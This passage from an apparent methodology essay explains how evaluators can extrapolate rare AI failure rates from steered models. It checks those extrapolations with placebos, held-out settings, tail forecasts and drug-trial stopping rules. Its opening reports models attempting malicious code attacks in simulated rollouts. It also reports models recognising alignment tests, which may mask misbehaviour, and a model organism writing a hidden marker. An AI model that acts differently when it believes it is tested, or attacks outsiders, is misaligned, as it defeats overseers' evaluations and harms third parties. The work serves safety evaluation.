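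Steering has an advantage over stating a fact because the vector acts on every token, while the text the model writes later can weaken the effect of a stated fact. Repeating the replay with steering towards "this is real" would help to distinguish between the explanations. If this stopped the attacks and random vectors of the same size did not, the model's belief about whether the situation was real probably mattered.

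The case for steering is stronger with the newer models, where telling the model that a circumstance holds has not settled how it would behave. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of rollouts, compared with 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of rollouts, and the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

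An evaluator could steer Opus 5.5 away from that recognition and see whether attacks return. If they returned, and steering in random directions did not have the same effect, the low attack rate would appear to result from the test. Otherwise, if attacks stayed rare, the evaluator would still need to show that steering had removed the recognition. On MMLU, Donnelly and colleagues' model organism still wrote its marker in nine out of ten replies after steering, and none of their detectors could have reliably predicted which replies would contain it.

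## How can an extrapolation be checked before anyone relies on it?

Evaluators who cannot observe the model in the conditions they care about can still test their method of inference in conditions where they can check the answer. These tests catch many bad extrapolations, but they cannot prove that a particular one is right.

This example uses invented numbers. An evaluator steers a model towards insecure code and wants to know how often the unsteered model (α = 0) would write it.

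| Setting α | Rollouts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| 3 | 2,500 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |

A straight line fitted to the log-rates implies that the failure rate falls 3.9-fold per unit of α and is about 0.013 per cent at α = 0, or one failure in 7,500 rollouts. The evaluator has also run the unaltered model 2,000 times and seen no failures. As in the Python case, this excludes rates above about 0.15 per cent, but 2,000 runs are too few to test an estimate as low as 0.013 per cent.

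### Choices to make before seeing the rates

The evaluator should choose the scale before looking at the results. If we plot the same four log-rates against α² instead of α, the line gives a rate of 0.12 per cent at α = 0, nine times the rate we get using α. Someone who tries several scales can get almost any answer within that range and keep the most reassuring one. It is better to choose the scale for a theoretical reason, such as the argument that tilting a model's probabilities can make the log-rate straight in α.

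The same applies to the settings, the number of rollouts at each, the judge and the sampling method. A setting that yields no failures should stay in the fit, because leaving it out raises the estimate, as it does in Logit Path Extrapolation. The logarithm of zero is undefined, but Poisson regression can use a count of zero because it models the counts directly.

### Predicting a rate the evaluator already has

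The next step is to hide the measured setting nearest the target and predict it from the others. In the example, a line through the rates at α = 5, 4 and 3 predicts 0.204 per cent at α = 2, or about 10 failures in 5,000 rollouts, which is what the evaluator observed. Hiding α = 3 or 4 instead would only test interpolation.

The target is two units beyond the last measurement, so the evaluator should also test a prediction over that distance. A line through only the measurements at α = 5 and α = 4 predicts a rate of 0.19 per cent at α = 2, again close to the measured rate.

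These successes are weaker evidence than they look. With so few failures, chance could make the three-setting prediction and the measured rate differ by a factor of up to about 2.4, so the evaluator could not treat a smaller mismatch as a warning. If the log-rate has constant curvature, the error in the log-rate is 3.3 times as large at α = 0 as at α = 2, so a 2.4-fold error that passes the check would correspond to a 17-fold error in the final estimate.

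The rival line drawn against α² also passes. It predicts 18 failures at α = 2, where the evaluator saw 10, and sampling error can explain the gap. More rollouts at α = 2 and α = 3 would distinguish the two lines better than more rollouts at the top of the range.

### How much curvature could the data hide?

An evaluator can test for curvature by adding a squared term to the line. In the example, the best estimate of the curvature is zero, so the evaluator might report that the test found no significant curvature. A more useful report would include how much curvature the test could have missed. With these counts, the slope of the natural log-rate could change by up to about 0.4 per unit of α in either direction. The table shows the effect at α = 0.

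| Assumption about the log-rate | Failure rate at α = 0 |
|---|---|
| Straight line, allowing for sampling error | 0.006 to 0.03% |
| 3-fold to 5-fold fall per unit, starting from exactly 0.2% | 0.008 to 0.022% |
| The same, allowing for sampling error at α = 2 | 0.004 to 0.04% |
| Constant curvature, estimated from the data | 0.0008 to 0.2% |

The measured rates fall by factors of 4, 3.75 and 4 from one setting to the next, so a range of 3 to 5 looks generous. The resulting interval widens with distance, as it should. The highest possible rate is 1.7 times the lowest at α = 1, 2.8 times at α = 0 and 7.7 times at α = −2. But the last row of the table allows a far wider interval, because the data do not rule out a slope that changes substantially below α = 2.

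Collecting more data of the same kind would take many rollouts. With ten times as many at every setting, 105,000 in all, the curved fit would determine the rate at α = 0 to within a factor of about 2.4. Running the unaltered model 105,000 times instead would produce about 14 failures and determine the rate to within a factor of about 1.8. At this failure rate, extrapolation saves work only if the evaluator has independent reason to believe that the log-rate is linear in α.

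### Other directions, and directions that should do nothing

Every steering vector leaves the model unaltered at α = 0. An evaluator can therefore build a second vector from different texts, repeat the measurements and see whether the two extrapolated lines meet at α = 0. The logit path allows the same check, because replacing the reference model N gives another path through the same model M.

Suppose the second direction produces failure rates of 10, 2 and 0.4 per cent at its own settings of 3, 2 and 1. Extending its line to α = 0 gives 0.08 per cent, six times the first estimate. If sampling error cannot explain the difference, at least one of the lines is wrong, and the evaluator can tell this without sampling the unaltered model. Agreement would be less informative, because both directions could miss the same kind of failure. The check is stronger when the two vectors point in clearly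 different directions and come from separate sets of examples.

Random vectors of the same length can also serve as placebos here, to show how many failures come from damage to the model. But a random vector may disturb a model less than one built from real activations. Researchers can make a stricter placebo by mixing the secure and insecure examples, splitting them at random into two groups, and scaling the difference between the groups' average activations to the length of the real vector.

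In the example, the real vector at α = 5 causes failures in 12 per cent of rollouts. If placebos of equal length cause failures in 0.1 per cent, damage is probably a minor factor. If the placebos cause failures in 4 per cent, a large share of the real vector's failures may be unrelated to the model's own tendency to write insecure code. The evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting 4 from 12, because the two effects may not be additive. Weaker settings, where the placebos have little effect, would be safer.

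### Direct counts and models with known failure rates

If the estimate of 0.013 per cent is right, the evaluator would need about 22,600 rollouts of the unaltered model to expect three failures, a little more than twice the 10,500 used for the steered measurements. Observing exactly three failures would put the rate between about 0.003 and 0.04 per cent, without any assumption about the curve. An evaluator who can run that many rollouts should do so.

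When failures are too rare to count directly, the evaluator can test the whole procedure on more common failures of a similar kind, or on model organisms trained to fail at known rates, as researchers have done for evaluation awareness. Whoever makes the estimates should not know the true rates, so that they cannot adjust the method to match them.

The errors on these known cases show how wide the interval for the real target should be. Suppose the evaluator tests 20 organisms and the worst estimate is wrong by a factor of 8. If the real target were a random draw from the same population as the organisms, its error would have a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all 20. An interval from one eighth of the estimate to eight times the estimate would then contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. But a failure that a researcher has trained into a model may be simpler than one that arises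 by accident, and the 95 per cent figure doesn't account for that difference.

### Forecasts tested on withheld queries

The most extensive checks of this kind concern a different extrapolation, from a small number of user queries to a large one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the highest probability of a harmful output that any single query will reach. They convert each query's probability p into a score:

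ψ = −log(−log p)

They then fit a line to the ten highest scores, using the method that Schwarzer and Niekum later analysed. The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by a constant. For example, if the worst query has a probability of 10⁻⁹ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 queries and about 0.2 per cent for 100,000.

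To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided these into small evaluation sets and separate, larger sets that stood in for deployment. When the method used 900 queries to forecast behaviour over 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72 per cent were.

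The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than tenfold must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. The researchers were mostly predicting the probability of one exact harmful sentence. That probability is often tiny, so a large relative error may matter little in practice. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

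The line fitted through the top ten scores gave forecasts that were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The many ordinary queries far from the tail provided little information about the worst ones. This supports fitting close to the target, even though the data there are sparse.

Jones and colleagues also noticed that their forecasts were slightly too high overall, and that this bias grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum trace it to estimating a line from a few top-ranked scores. Doing so raises forecasts on average for almost any sensible choice of sample sizes, whatever the model. Curvature in the tail can add to the bias or cancel some of it.

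An evaluation set can easily miss rare, high-risk cases, which makes the forecast too low. In a test with a simulated robot in a grid of cells, about 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps. The evaluation set contained 0.15 such layouts on average, so it had an 86 per cent chance of containing none, while the deployment set contained three on average and had about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. In an illustration with a language model guarding a password, a line fitted to ordinary prompts gave the worst prompt a probability of about 35 per cent of extracting the password. The actual probability was about 93 per cent, because the larger set included prompts optimised to extract it.

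Calibration on other cases helped, but not enough to rely on. In the grid test, a two-number correction to the original model's forecasts cut the squared error sixfold, but the error itself only about 2.4-fold. An evaluator should also hesitate to remove a known upward bias entirely, because the bias gives some protection against rare kinds of query missing from the evaluation set.

Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same pool, so their success rates apply only when real deployment queries resemble the evaluation queries. Testing on data withheld from that pool cannot show whether they do.

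### How far is too far?

Political scientists face a similar problem when they ask what would have happened under conditions that never occurred. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, give the example of a linear model in which one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000. The same model implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000. The model's confidence interval widens with distance from the data, but its calculation assumes that the relationship is linear everywhere.

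They prove that disagreement between models can grow in proportion to the distance from the data, which matches Shen and Meinshausen's result for curves with limited slopes. They also propose two ways to measure how far a question lies from the data without choosing a model.

One check is whether the condition in question falls inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. For a single variable this is the observed range, so α = 0 is outside. The check is more useful with several variables. Suppose the evaluator has measured short prompts at every α from 2 to 5, but long prompts only at 4 and 5. A long prompt at α = 2 lies outside the hull, although the data include both long prompts and α = 2. Such gaps are common. When King and Zeng asked what would happen if the autocracies in a widely used dataset became full democracies and the full democracies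 became autocracies, only 28.4 per cent of these hypothetical cases were inside the hull.

The other measure takes the difference on each variable as a share of its observed range and averages these shares. In the steering example, α = 0 is two thirds of the observed range away from the nearest setting. But if the evaluator also records nine features of the prompts that match exactly, the average distance falls to 0.067. In the democracy data, King and Zeng's rule of thumb would count a point within about 0.12 as near. Because an average can make a long extrapolation look short, an evaluator should look at the distance in α separately.

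These measures ignore any theory that justifies a longer extrapolation. King and Zeng accept in their reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), that theirs may be too conservative when stronger assumptions are correct. For steering, one such assumption would be that the log-rate follows a straight line, if there were a good argument for it. The limit on slopes is also an assumption, and it excludes sudden jumps.

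### Small steps and rules for stopping

Drug developers have to move from tested doses to untested ones when they first give a new drug to people. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) recommends that they set the largest permitted dose increase between groups in advance and choose smaller steps where the dose-response curve is steep. In each group, one person normally receives the drug before the others. The developers review the results before they raise the dose.

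The agency tightened its rules after a trial that began in London on 13 March 2006. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that activates immune cells. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes what happened to the six healthy men who received it. Trial staff started the men's infusions 10 minutes apart. Severe headaches began about an hour after infusion, and within 16 hours all six men were critically ill with failing organs, though all survived.

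The dose in the TGN1412 antibody trial had seemed very cautious. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, recounts that monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram and that the men received 0.1, one five-hundredth as much. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, the antibody's target is distributed differently on human immune cells, so the drug caused a different kind of response in people than in monkeys. The large safety margin on the dose did not protect the men, because the developers had also gone from monkeys to humans. An evaluator does something similar when they calibrate a steering vector on chat prompts and use it to draw conclusions about agents.

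A longer wait after the first infusion would have spared most of the volunteers. An expert group under Gordon Duff later recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and waiting for any reaction, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) also recommended that trial protocols estimate how many adverse reactions to expect at each dose. A result far from the estimate is then evidence against the reasoning behind the next dose, even if nobody has been seriously hurt.

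Evaluators can do the same, although they usually move from common failures towards rare ones. In the example, the next step is α = 1, where the line predicts a failure rate of 0.052 per cent. The evaluator should record that prediction, run enough rollouts to test it, and continue towards α = 0 only if the number of failures agrees with it. About 5,800 rollouts would give three expected failures, a quarter of the number of rollouts needed at α = 0.

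Stopping rules need enough data to work. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes a common design for cancer trials that gives each dose to three patients. If one has serious toxicity, up to three more patients receive the same dose, and it is judged too high if two or more of the group are affected. A dose that seriously harms one patient in ten would pass this test 91 per cent of the time. A steering check based on ten failures can be similarly lenient.

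An evaluator's rules should also state when to give no estimate, as ALE's do when failures at the anchor are too common or too few. In the example, the evaluator might decide in advance to abstain under any of these conditions:

- the withheld rate differs from its prediction by more than a factor of 2.4
- placebo directions cause more than a tenth as many failures as the real one
- two directions disagree at α = 0 by more than sampling error can explain
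- the target lies further from the data than any distance at which the method has worked on known cases

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but changing them after a failed check would defeat their purpose. The European Medicines Agency does not let developers repeat a dose that has triggered a rule against further escalation. An evaluator whose extrapolation fails a check should likewise not try new fitting ranges until one passes. They can still report the upper limit from direct sampling, which doesn't depend on the fitted line.

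### A change between the last measurement and the target

Checks on measured settings cannot rule out a change that begins below the lowest setting measured. Drug trials have missed such changes even after careful dose escalation. Karakunnel and colleagues describe the drug BIA 10-2474, which raised no safety concerns in single doses of up to 100 milligrams. In a trial in Rennes in 2016, volunteers took 50 milligrams a day for five days. Several developed severe neurological symptoms and one died. Repeated dosing had effects that single doses twice as large had not shown.

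A change can also be missed because it appears only after a test has ended. Attarwala recounts that the antiviral drug fialuridine showed no sign of liver damage in an initial examination of 43 patients treated for two or four weeks. In a later trial, one patient's liver began to fail in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage, and five of them died. A stopping rule prevents harm only if the warning comes early enough, so evaluators have reason to test long tasks directly rather than infer their failure rates from short ones.

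In the steering example, suppose the unaltered model also fails in a second way, in 0.05 per cent of rollouts, and this failure becomes ten times rarer with each unit of α. At α = 2 its rate is 0.0005 per cent, so 5,000 rollouts would contain 0.025 such failures on average. The prediction of the withheld result would succeed and the curvature test would show no curvature, but the true rate of both kinds of failure combined at α = 0 would be 0.063 per cent, almost five times the estimate.

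A measurement at α = 1 would hardly help, because the second kind of failure would raise the rate there only from 0.052 to 0.057 per cent. A second steering direction might reveal this kind of failure, but only if it did not suppress it as well. Direct sampling would reveal it readily. In 22,600 rollouts of the unaltered model, the evaluator would expect about 14 failures instead of three, and most would be of this second kind, which the steered models had almost never produced.

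The 2,000 clean rollouts of the unaltered model cannot confirm the estimate of 0.013 per cent, but they limit how common any hidden kind of failure can be. If each unit of α continues to change the rate by a factor of 3 to 5, the evaluator could report a rate between 0.004 and 0.04 per cent. Without that assumption, the evaluator could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate on these prompts is below about 0.15 per cent.
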